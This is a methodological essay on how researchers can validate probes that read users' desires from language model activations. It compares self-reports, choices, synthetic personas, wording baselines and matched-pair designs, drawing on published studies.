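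Users rated the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own randomized tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

The study compared averages over whole timelines. It didn't check whether individual users clicked on the tweets they said they didn't want, so it provides no error rate for clicks as labels. Users' stated preferences weren't especially high-minded either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by those preferences, hostility towards the reader's own political side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

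How can people spend more time on something without wanting it more? Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, propose a model in which a user has an impulsive side (system 1) and a reflective side (system 2). After each item, her impulsive side carries her straight on to the next with probability $p$. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability $q$, and until it loses interest each item is worth $\bar{v}$ to it on average. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Her expected session length $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ to her reflective side are

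$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term comes from items she consumes while her reflective side is still interested. The second comes from items she consumes afterwards because she hasn't managed to stop. If the net benefit would be negative, she foresees this and stays away, so both quantities are zero.

Take $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 2$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0$. She consumes five items on average and gains 5. The platform can lengthen her sessions to eight items in two ways. More interesting content, with $q = 0.875$, raises her gain to 8. Content that is merely harder to put down, with $p = 0.75$, cuts it to 2. The platform can't tell these cases apart from session length alone. As $p$ rises further, her sessions keep getting longer until, at $p = 5/6$, she stays for ten items and gains nothing. If $p$ rises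 above that, she quits altogether.

A strong pull isn't always bad for her. If the items that are hard to put down are also more valuable, say $\bar{v} = 2 + 0.8p$, her gain increases from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and declines only after that. A researcher therefore can't discard every choice that looks impulsive.

The same ambiguity could arise in chat. An assistant that ends each reply with a tempting question may keep the writer talking for forty messages, so the length of the chat wouldn't show that she wanted a long discussion. Her return the next day would be better evidence, because in the model only the reflective side decides whether to visit. Choices she makes in advance, such as a setting for how blunt replies should be, have a similar advantage.

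Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the true ones, but they acknowledge that one could instead say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. On the action theory of desire, someone who reaches for another potato chip does want it at that moment. So an impulsive choice can be a correct label for a claim about what the writer wants right now, even if it is the wrong label for a claim about what she would want on reflection.

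### Why a choice isn't automatically the better record

Researchers have for years measured people's appetite for risk with careful choice tasks that offer clear options and real money, and the results are surprisingly unstable. That instability is a reason not to assume that such a task is more trustworthy than a questionnaire.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk preference. Participants rated their own willingness to take risks, reported how often they did risky things like smoking or gambling, and completed behavioural tasks, mostly with real payouts, such as choosing between lotteries. Six months later, 109 of them took the measures again. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.68 for self-ratings and 0.65 for reported frequencies,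 but only 0.46 for the tasks.

The tasks also correlated weakly with each other, averaging 0.08, compared with 0.20 among the self-ratings. They were worse at tracking risky behaviour outside the laboratory, correlating at 0.03 with the reported frequencies, compared with 0.13 for self-ratings. A much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), pooled data from 579,114 respondents and estimated reliability (how closely a measurement agrees with itself when repeated) at 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for frequencies and 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

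These numbers are weaker evidence against revealed choice than they seem. A stable self-rating can still be wrong. The frequency measures are also self-reports, so some of their agreement with the self-ratings may come from the shared format. Frey and colleagues also suggest that the payouts in the tasks may have been too small for people to take seriously.

Still, the results are a good reason not to label a standing preference from a single choice. What people do over months can be very stable, at least in some areas. In Bagaïni and colleagues' analysis, reliability was 0.91 for reported smoking but only 0.18 for ethical risks. For a passing want, such as the writer's hope for praise tonight, low stability over six months is no defect, because the want isn't expected to last that long.

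### Giving people a goal

A researcher can assign a person a goal and record how she pursues it, instead of finding out what she already wants. Mind2Web contains 2,350 recordings of people carrying out assigned tasks on websites, and AndroidControl has 15,283 from phone apps. Each recording includes the screens, the person's actions and a description of the task. The datasets were built to train agents that turn instructions into actions, but *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) has models infer the goal from the screens and actions.

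When a researcher assigns the goal, it is in writing before the person does anything, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's memory, self-knowledge or interpretation of the actions. The clicks still come from real people, who take detours along the way. If a model infers the wrong goal, the researcher can usually tell.

Some errors remain. Someone asked to delete all emails from a certain sender might search, find none and stop, and no reader could recover the goal from those actions. Annotators for Mind2Web checked that the actions matched the task, but AndroidControl had no such check, and Cohen and colleagues describe its labels as noisier. However, if the check removes every recording in which the actions don't reveal the goal, the remaining data will make goals look easier to infer than they are in ordinary life.

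Even with clean recordings, people differ over what the goal was. In earlier work that Cohen and colleagues cite, goals written by different people for the same recording matched in 80% of web cases and 76% of phone cases. Someone who chooses a flight for its price can make the same clicks as someone who chooses it for its departure time. Cohen and colleagues suggest treating these figures as a practical upper limit on performance. That seems reasonable as a rough guide, although the people writing the goals, like outside annotators, can agree and still be wrong.

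The larger limitation is that the participant doesn't want the flight. Her assigned goal has no purpose behind it, so she has no budget to protect, nobody to visit, and no reason to drop the plan halfway if it seems like a bad idea. In a chat version, a researcher might tell half the participants to seek encouragement and the other half to seek criticism. The labels would be certain, but the messages would reflect how participants think someone who wants encouragement or criticism writes. Participants would also tend to reuse words from their instructions, and a probe could learn those words instead of the desire.

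Recording people's own goals avoids this. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses two months of logs from 90 people's everyday phone use, supplied by a smartphone manufacturer. When the software detected a switch between apps, the participant filled in a short statement of what they were trying to do. These labels describe the participants' own goals, but they are still self-reports and have the same problems as other self-reports. They also describe the immediate action more than the reason for it. One example in the paper is ordering a latte without ice through a particular app, which leaves out why the person wanted the coffee. The 90 people supplied only part of the benchmark's 72,511 intentions, and language models generated the rest.

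### When report and choice conflict

Researchers should decide how to handle conflicts between records before they see any of the probe's output, or they will be tempted to trust whichever record agrees with it. They should base the weight they give each record on the claim they are testing.

For a claim about one message, the person's choice should override her blind self-report if she knew both options, could have had either, and received the one she picked, and if the options' positions were random. To guard against impulse, the interface can let her change her choice a minute later, before the reply arrives. If any of these conditions isn't met, the self-report supplies the label.

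For a standing preference, the researcher should accept the self-report unless a run of sound choices on different occasions contradicts it. In that case there is no good basis for preferring either record, so the researcher should leave the person out of the main score and report separately how often the probe agrees with each record.

So if the writer says she wants criticism but then picks the praise, knowing she will get only the reply she picks, her label for that evening is "praise". Her label for the year stays "criticism" until she has picked praise on many other evenings too.

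## Using synthetic personas as a source of labels

Self-reports and choices both leave some doubt about what a person wanted. Researchers can avoid that doubt by inventing a synthetic persona and either writing its messages themselves or having a language model write them. If the researcher decides that the persona wants praise, the label is set to "praise" before any messages are written.

A researcher can also generate thousands of personas without recruiting anyone, and can control them in ways that aren't possible with real people. Two personas can send the same story with the same closing words and differ only in what they want, as in Kwon's matched pairs. The drawback is that personas don't actually want anything, so the generator determines how the assigned want is linked to the message.

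### How to build a persona dataset

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, wanted to know whether Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model, represents the user it is talking to. They couldn't find human conversations with suitable labels, so they generated 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns. The labels were age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A dataset about desires would follow the same steps.

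They divided each trait into categories, such as child, adolescent, adult and older adult for age. Then they prompted GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write whole conversations, including both the user's and the assistant's turns. The prompt for a male user included his gender, a request for creative topics, and the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." Some prompts also allowed the user to state the trait outright, for example by mentioning a diploma. They generated between 1,000 and 1,500 conversations for each category.

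Instructing the generator to reflect the trait is a problem for validation because it asks for messages that make the label visible. A real man asking about a tax form may write nothing that reflects his gender. Similarly, an equivalent prompt for desires would produce messages that reveal a wish for praise, but a real person with that wish may not reveal it in her message.

Chen and colleagues then checked the quality of the conversations by having GPT-4 classify the users. It agreed with the assigned label for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for status. Most of the disagreements about age were between neighbouring categories. There is no agreement figure for education, because GPT-4 couldn't determine a user's education unless the user stated it. Chen and colleagues also dropped non-binary users, after finding that the generated conversations confused gender identity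 with sexual orientation. This kind of check can catch a generator that doesn't follow its instructions, but it can't show that real people in a category write this way, since GPT-4 may share the generator's stereotypes.

To train the probes, the researchers added "I think the [attribute] of this user is" after each conversation and saved the activations at the last token. On the held-out 20% of conversations, the best layer gave an accuracy of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for status. Probes that read activations at the end of the user's message were slightly less accurate, at 0.91 to 0.96. Accuracy levelled off after about 300 to 500 conversations per category.

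It is a little odd that the probe scored 0.96 on education, a trait that GPT-4 often couldn't determine. GPT-4 may just have been cautious, whereas a probe has to pick an answer. But the probe may also have learned how the generators write when asked for a user with little schooling. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that wording alone predicts all four labels almost as well as the probes do.

### The same probes on real people

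Chen and colleagues tested their probes on 3,044 Reddit users whose gender annotators had worked out from the tags beside their usernames, giving the model five comments from each user. Without retraining, the gender probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on men and on women) of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the probe at the end of the user's message. So some of what the probes learned from invented users carries over to real people, at least for gender.

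The other test was a user study with 19 participants, 11 women and 8 men. They asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, and in some conditions a dashboard displayed the probes' outputs as they chatted. The researchers compared these outputs with the participants' self-reported age, gender and education, but didn't ask about socioeconomic status. After six turns, the average accuracy over the three traits was 78%. The researchers don't report a separate figure for each trait.

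Accuracy improved during the conversations, but mostly for men. Averaged over all turns, it was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. One woman asked for camping ideas, and the probes classified her as a man with some schooling. Another got the same classification after writing that she didn't own any dresses.

Chen and colleagues were mainly testing a dashboard design, and their study is weak evidence that the probes can tell real people apart. Every participant had at least a college degree, and 17 of the 19 were between 18 and 34. If the other two were under 65, a program that called everyone a college-educated adult and flipped a coin for gender would average about 83%, compared with the probes' 78%. That program relies on knowledge of the sample that the probes didn't have. The six-turn figure also comes from at most 14 people, because only six of the women had more than four turns.

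A probe's output is better evidence about the model than about the user. One man complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, while the dashboard showed him as female. The probe seems to have correctly read how the model represented him, even though that representation was wrong, and the researchers saw this several times. Another participant said of the dashboard, "It makes me analyze how I was speaking", which is a good reason to hide a desire probe's output until the conversation is over.

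### When the label arrives through a stereotype

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticise the Chen dataset because the traits appear in it mostly as stereotypes supplied by the generator, so the effect of a stereotype can't be separated from the effect of knowing the trait. To separate them, they wrote the user's side of 14,000 conversations from templates and had three open models generate the replies.

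Each conversation opened with an introduction that either stated a trait ("I am a 16-year-old") or gave no information. In the next six rounds, the user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical of some group, like miso soup for Asian users. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, with "no information" as a possible answer.

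When users did not state their identity, stereotypes substantially changed the probes' predictions. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe labelled users "Asian" in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were zero and 24.6%.

Stating an identity helped, but the probes sometimes still chose a stereotyped group instead. When a simulated user told Gemma she was white and then mentioned items associated with another race, the probe chose the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. It did the same with non-binary users. In these cases, Gemma's probe chose the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of readings and the stated group in 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama was more robust, although its probe still assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

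Some of this may come from errors in the probes, which were trained only on introductions but applied up to six rounds later. Even in neutral conversations with no mention of age, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". But Gemma's own answers partly confirm the shift. When users' interests clashed with their stated gender, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender more often in answers to indirect questions, such as requests for advice. The increase was between 7.8% and 26.3% of answers. When users asked directly ("What is my gender?"), the models generally didn't mention the stereotyped gender.

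Synthetic personas can also reflect stereotypes about desires. Suppose a writer says she only wants someone to celebrate with her, then mentions her writing workshop, two rejections and a famous editor's memoir. A generator prompted to create a persona who wants harsh criticism might well use those same details, and a probe trained on its output could then predict that she wants harsh criticism despite what she said. A researcher can test for this by writing personas who state one desire and then mention details that suggest the opposite.

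### How the choice of cue changes the result

A researcher who invents a user also has to decide how to describe that user to the model. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods. Four of them put either a name typical of the persona or an explicit statement of the trait in either the system prompt (the hidden instructions to the model) or the user's message. The other two supply an earlier conversation, written either by a real person and taken from PRISM, or by a language model. Seven models answered 1,666 questions for each of ten personas, which differed in age, gender or race.

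The researchers used no probes. They looked at whether the answers differed between personas, for example whether a model advised men and women differently about seeing a doctor. Across 24 combinations of task and trait, the number with a statistically significant difference depended heavily on the cue:

| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
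| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation written by a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

The disagreement is larger than the counts suggest. Another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only two of the nine combinations where human conversations made a difference. On two tasks, earlier conversations and explicit statements even tended to push the results for Black and White personas in opposite directions.

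Yet the answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, probably because the questions vary far more than the personas do. Answers under two cues can be nearly identical overall and still differ in the small part that depends on the user, which is the part that matters for a probe. Weeber and colleagues had only five conversations per persona and didn't control their topics, so the human conversations aren't a perfect standard either. Their advice to use several cues seems right for desires as well. A study in which the personas always state the want ("I'm looking for encouragement") can't support a claim about people who hint at it.

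### From inserted cues to natural conversations

Holmov and colleagues measured a related problem in probes themselves with a transfer test, in which probes trained on inserted cues did badly on natural conversations. How to interpret this drop in performance depends on where the labels came from.

For the natural conversations, Holmov and colleagues got labels for 13 user attributes by asking the model. They showed it a conversation followed by a multiple-choice question about the user, such as which emotional state was most likely, and recorded the probability it gave to each option letter. Because the order of the options can affect a model's answer, they used at least four layouts per attribute and rotated the options until every answer had appeared at every letter. They averaged the probabilities over the layouts to get the model's revealed belief, and used the most probable option as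 the label for the probes.

Their main method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses the averaged beliefs to find a compact summary of the user inside the model. One copy of the model reads the conversation, and a second copy sees only the question. The method adds information from the first copy to the second:

$$\tilde{h}_S = h_S + B A h_T$$

Here $h_T$ is the first copy's activation and $h_S$ is the second's. The matrix $A$ compresses $h_T into 128 numbers, and $B$ writes them into the second copy. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, pushing the second copy's answers towards those of a model given the conversation. Linear probes on the 128 numbers recovered the model's beliefs with a macro-F1 of 0.66 to 0.68, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for probes on the full activations.

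For the transfer test, the researchers also made 15,000 messages with inserted cues and labeled each one with whatever its cue stated. A typical message began "Hi! I don't have much money" and continued with an unrelated request about tax returns. Probes trained on these messages were almost perfect on new messages of the same kind, but only slightly better than guessing on natural conversations, where guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.34.

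The high scores are less impressive than they look because the probes could reach 0.99 by recognising sentences from the training data. Each category had only four fixed phrasings, and the researchers held out requests, not phrasings.

The low scores are harder to interpret, because two things changed at once:

| | Label is what the cue states | Label is the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with inserted cues | 0.98–0.99 | not reported |
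| Natural conversations | impossible, as there is no cue | 0.39–0.43 |

Both the text and the target changed, so either could have caused the drop. Models presumably accept most of what users plainly tell them. If so, the two kinds of label are nearly the same on the cued messages, and most of the drop comes from the text. Scoring the top right cell would show whether this is right.

Noise in the labels can't explain the drop. The model's answers varied between layouts (on average, 72% to 78% of them agreed with the majority), but probes trained on natural conversations still scored about 0.70 against the same labels. "Natural" is a slightly loose description, since more than half of that corpus was adversarial prompts from a safety dataset.

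Whatever the cause, 0.43 says nothing about how often the probes were right about people, because nobody asked the users anything.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Several recent studies have compared simulated users with real ones on the same tasks. One of them, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), gave 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 language models, all playing the customer. Among the people, 29.0% of turns were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once and complain less. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Because the people were also playing assigned roles, customers with real problems may differ even more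 from the simulators.

The gap also depends on who the real users are. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared an assistant's success rate with simulated and real users at six levels of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results from a probe tested only on personas could also match some groups of real people less well than others, and the persona data wouldn't reveal it.

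Individual messages differ as well. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated messages were wordier and easier to read than real ones, with fewer grammatical errors and much more positive feedback. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a language model rated how much 998 real messages and model-written versions of them sounded like a user. The real messages averaged 4.07 out of 5 and the model-written versions averaged 2.94.

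Evidence is mixed on whether better simulators can fix this. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found that UserLM, a model trained on real user messages, generally came closer to real behaviour. But in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a version of UserLM scored only 62.0, well below the best general-purpose models, perhaps because it followed the task instructions poorly. They also told GPT-5-mini how real users behave, which improved some features but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

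These differences matter for a probe because it learns how often each sign goes with each want, and the generator decides that. Suppose a probe relies entirely on exclamation marks, and the numbers are as follows:

| | Personas | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Share who want praise | 50% | 70% |
| Exclamation marks among those who want praise | 80% | 40% |
| Exclamation marks among those who want criticism | 10% | 30% |

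The probe outputs "praise" when it finds an exclamation mark and "criticism" otherwise. It is right 85% of the time on the personas ($0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.9$) but only 49% of the time on real people ($0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.7$), which is worse than the 70% it would get by always answering "praise". More personas from the same generator wouldn't help, since the probe has already learned correctly how the generator uses exclamation marks.

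### What an assigned want can establish

Personas are well suited to testing whether a probe responds to a known difference. A researcher can take 200 stories, write each message twice, changing only the assigned want, and count how often the decoded desire also changes. If it rarely changes, even when the personas hint strongly at what they want, the probe is unlikely to work on people, and the researcher has avoided paying for a survey. If it usually changes, the probe is sensitive to that difference, at least as this generator expresses it.

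To test whether the probe is accurate about a person, the researcher needs someone who has a desire of their own and an independent record of that desire. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on personas and then ran them on human text, which is a sensible order. A desire study could do the same and check its probes against blind self-reports, provided that its participants want different things.

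More elaborate personas wouldn't remove the need for this step. A researcher could invent someone who asks for bluntness while hoping for praise, and the label would still be certain. But the researcher would have to decide how common such people are and what they write, which only real people's messages can show.

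## Separating the desire from the wording of the message

Even if a label is certain, a probe can learn to predict it from words that often appear with it, such as "blunt" in messages from people who want criticism. The probe will then fail on the writer, who asks for her story to be pulled to pieces but doesn't use the word "blunt".

A researcher can't remove the influence of wording altogether, because the model learns about the writer's desire only from her text. The question is whether the probe relies on particular words and habits of style, which the next person may not share, or on something that stays the same when people express one desire in different ways. A researcher can measure how well the words predict the label without using a language model, and can also write messages that express the same desire in different words or different desires in similar words.

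### Measuring what the words alone reveal

The usual tool for the measurement is an *n-gram classifier*. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. "Please be blunt" contains three word 1-grams and two word 2-grams, "please be" and "be blunt". Character n-grams such as "blun" also match "bluntly", and they can include punctuation. The simplest version, a bag-of-words classifier, ignores word order.

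The researcher counts the n-grams in each message and usually scales the counts to emphasize rare n-grams. TF-IDF, a common scheme, multiplies each count by $\ln(N/m)$, where $N$ is the number of messages and $m$ is the number that contain the n-gram. A word found in 10 of 1,000 messages gets a factor of 4.6, and a word found in 900 gets 0.1. A logistic classifier then learns one weight per n-gram, just as a logistic probe learns one weight per activation. The classifier's accuracy on held-out messages is the *wording baseline*.

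The baseline has to use the same training messages, labels and test split as the probe. Pranjal Garg explains why in *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026). In principle, a description computed from the text can hold as much information as the text. The baseline measures how much a simple classifier can learn from that description using only the probe's training data. If the probe does better, the language model has contributed either knowledge from its own training or computation on this message. The baseline requires no access to the model, so anyone can compute it for a published study that released its messages, labels and splits.

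### Ceiling, headroom and the normalised score

Garg pairs the baseline with a *ceiling*, the best score that any reader of the full text could reach. The gap between the two is the *headroom*, and the normalised score $U$ is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

For a numerical target $T$, the baseline and ceiling are

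$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)} \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

where $O$ is the restricted information, such as n-gram counts, and $I$ is the full input. Each is the largest share of the variation in $T$ that someone could predict from that information. For categories such as praise and criticism, Garg uses accuracy instead.

Headroom can disappear in two ways. If every sender states her wish in stock phrases, a word counter already gets everything right, so the baseline equals the ceiling. If everyone sends the same sentence, as the hundred people did earlier, the ceiling drops to the baseline. Both are then 70%, the share who wanted praise, and no probe can show anything on that dataset.

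A fall in a probe's raw score can therefore mean that the messages became less informative. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, a task where the baseline and ceiling can be computed exactly. When the simulated data became noisier, the probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and $U$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Real people's messages probably reveal less than those of synthetic personas, so if a desire probe scores lower on real people, part of the drop may come from the messages.

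Nobody knows the ceiling for desires. Garg mostly sets the ceiling to 1 for published language-model probes, which can only lower a positive $U$. For desires, 1 is surely too high, since some messages don't reveal what their senders want. A researcher could estimate the ceiling by having careful readers guess what the senders wanted and scoring the guesses against the senders' blind self-reports. This estimate is probably too low, which makes $U$ too large, so it makes sense to report $U$ with both ceilings. With a baseline of 0.70 and a probe at 0.78, $U$ is 0.27 if the ceiling is 1 and 0.53 if it is 0.85.

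### The user-attribute probes, reanalysed

Garg applied this method to the probes that Chen and colleagues trained on conversations written to reflect each user's traits. The n-gram classifier used single words, pairs of words, and runs of two to four characters:

| Trait | Wording baseline (95% interval) | Probe after a prompt about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
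| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every probe in the third column scored within the baseline's interval, and every probe in the last column scored below the baseline. The baseline was about as high (0.91 to 0.98) when the classifier was given only the user's turns, so the cues are in what the invented users write.

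For gender, the rounded figures give

$$U = \frac{0.94 - 0.92}{1 - 0.92} = \frac{0.02}{0.08} = 0.25$$

and Garg's unrounded figures give 0.27. It would be a mistake to conclude that the probe recovers a quarter of what the words miss. Chen and colleagues tested the gender probe on 480 conversations, so a difference of two points amounts to about ten of them. If the true baseline were 0.89, the bottom of its interval, $U$ would be 0.45. If it were 0.94, $U$ would be zero. A small headroom magnifies every error, because a one-point change in the probe's accuracy changes $U$ by 0.01 divided by the headroom. That is about 0.13 for gender and 0.5 for age. Garg's values for the four traits range from −0.24 to 0.27, and Garg recommends ignoring them here and comparing the raw scores.

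Garg also trained the n-gram classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for status. The released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generator's style. That is plausible for age and status, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. But for gender it reached only 0.77, almost the same as the classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations. Llama-2-Chat's conversations seem to contain weaker gender cues, and the cues learned from GPT-3.5 work quite well on them.

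The published probes have no scores on this split. A score that stayed at 0.94 while the baseline fell to 0.76 would have been good evidence that a probe had learned more than wording.

The model may still have an internal picture of its user. The conversations were written to reveal each trait, so a high wording baseline was almost guaranteed, and Garg says explicitly that the published accuracies can neither establish a user model nor rule one out. Chen and colleagues also have evidence beyond probe accuracy, since altering the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's answers. Settling the question by decoding alone would require conversations whose wording doesn't cue the trait.

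Probes can score much lower on conversations that give fewer clues about the user. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (June 2026) trained probes on conversation histories to predict users' demographic groups, and the probes' macro-F1 was mostly below 0.3.

Some probes score well above the wording baseline. Garg reanalysed published probes for whether a statement is true, which researchers had trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The wording baseline scored 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97. Words that distinguish true from false comparisons don't help distinguish true from false translations, so the probes must have used something other than those words.

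### Adding the activations to the words

Comparing a probe with a separate baseline can hide what the probe contributes. Suppose senders have one of two equally common wishes, and 80 of 100 state theirs in obvious words while 20 only hint at it. A word classifier gets the 80 right and guesses on the rest, for a total of about 90. A probe that detects the hinted wishes perfectly but ignores the stated ones gets 20 right and guesses on 80, for a total of about 60. The probe scores 30 points below the baseline, and $U$ is −3, even though it gets all 20 hinted wishes right and the word classifier can only guess at them.

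Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a remedy. They train one classifier on the baseline features $B$ together with the activations $H$, train another on the baseline features with zeros in place of the activations, and subtract:

$$\text{Perf}([B; H]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

The comparison now measures what the activations add to the words, without penalizing them for lacking information the words already supply. In the example, the combined classifier could get all 100 right, a gain of 10 points.

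The choice between ordinary subtraction and conditional probing matters in practice, at least for grammar. Hewitt and colleagues studied how well the layers of ELMo, an older language model, predict a word's part of speech. With subtraction, the first contextual layer beat the baseline by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16, which suggests that the second layer had lost information. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word itself already provided. The choice of method made little difference for sentiment.

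Conditional probing doesn't measure the gain from adding activations against a ceiling, which made it misleading in Garg's simulation. When the data became noisier, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which made the model look worse, but the probe's share of the headroom stayed at 0.95. Dividing the conditional gain by the headroom combines the two methods. With ideal classifiers and unlimited data, the combined score is at least $U$, so $U$ is the more conservative measure.

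The conditional gain is the more useful measure for a desire study, because any real sample will mix stated and hinted wishes. The study should still publish the three accuracies behind it, from words alone, from activations alone, and from both.

Beating a wording baseline is limited evidence by itself, because the probe may be using the topic, or a general warmth of tone that a word counter can't learn from a few hundred messages. To rule these out, the researcher has to control the topic and tone of the messages.

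### Same ending, different desire

Kwon's matched pairs separate the desires for recognition and evaluation from the wording of the message. Both messages in a pair might end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now", but one opens with a remark about being proud of it and the other with a request to hear its flaws before publication. Since the text is identical where the probe is applied, any difference in the activations must come from the opening clause.

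If every message used one of the same two openings, the probe could learn to detect those openings, even though the messages end identically. Kwon therefore wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained the probe on seven of them, and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each phrasing had been held out once. The bag-of-words classifier scored only 0.48 because the words it had learned didn't occur in the held-out phrasings. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B still reached 1.00 at layer 24.

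Kwon also tested a deliberately flawed version of the design, in which the two kinds of opening used clearly different vocabulary and no phrasings were held out. The probe scored 1.00 at every layer, even layer 6, whereas in the clean design it scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 0.94 at layer 18. This shows how easily wording alone could have produced a perfect result.

Kwon takes the gradual rise as a sign that the model computes the intent as it processes the text. Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about their probes, whose accuracy generally increased with depth. But an n-gram classifier matches those probes' accuracy, so a rise with depth can't rule out that a probe is detecting wording. The results on held-out phrasings are much better evidence that it detects intent.

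Several variants deal with more specific suspicions. In the original pairs, only the senders who wanted evaluation gave an instruction, so the probe might have been detecting instructions. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which both kinds of sender make a request, one asking the assistant just to celebrate and the other asking it to be blunt. In another version, nobody mentions a preference. The sender remarks that the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother, or that it is going in a portfolio. Kwon also tried other pairs of intents. The last column below applies Garg's formula to Kwon's results, with a ceiling of 1:

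| What the senders want | Bag-of-words | Probe, across models | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation, stated | 0.46–0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with both sides making a request | 0.69 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.86–1.00 |
| The same, implied by context | 0.65 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.63–0.86 |
| To vent or to get a solution, stated | 0.79 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Support or help, implied by context | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.33–0.67 |

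Unlike the user-attribute probes, these probes have plenty of headroom, so $U$ is reasonably informative. They beat the word counter in every case, but by less when the desire is only implied. The support-or-help result is the weakest and perhaps the closest to ordinary life, where people mention a difficulty without saying whether they want sympathy or advice.

Implied desires raise another problem. A birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probe might be detecting warmth instead of the desire. To test this, Kwon wrote messages that combined each desire, recognition or evaluation, with both warm and neutral contexts. The probe was perfect within either context. When it was trained on the warm messages and tested on the neutral ones, its accuracy was 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 0.50.

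Kwon concludes that the probe detects intent, not warmth. That seems mostly right for the Qwen model. For the Llama model, the fall from 1.00 to 0.63 suggests that much of what the probe had learned was tied to its training context. Warmth alone would have produced a score near chance, so something about intent carries over, but a probe with that accuracy would be of little use.

### What matched pairs can't fix

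The messages have matching endings but different opening clauses, which still show the intent to anyone who reads the whole message. All eight phrasings of a request for evaluation mean roughly the same thing, so the probe may be detecting that meaning regardless of what this sender wants.

One way to check would be to keep the clause that states the desire but attribute the desire to someone else. Suppose a message begins "My brother always asks people to tear his work apart" and then presents the sender's own birdhouse. A probe that outputs "evaluation" is responding to the mention of criticism rather than to the sender's own desire. *What gives you away*, a 2026 post about how writing style affects user-attribute probes, found a similar problem in a probe for the user's mood, which only partly distinguished the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation.

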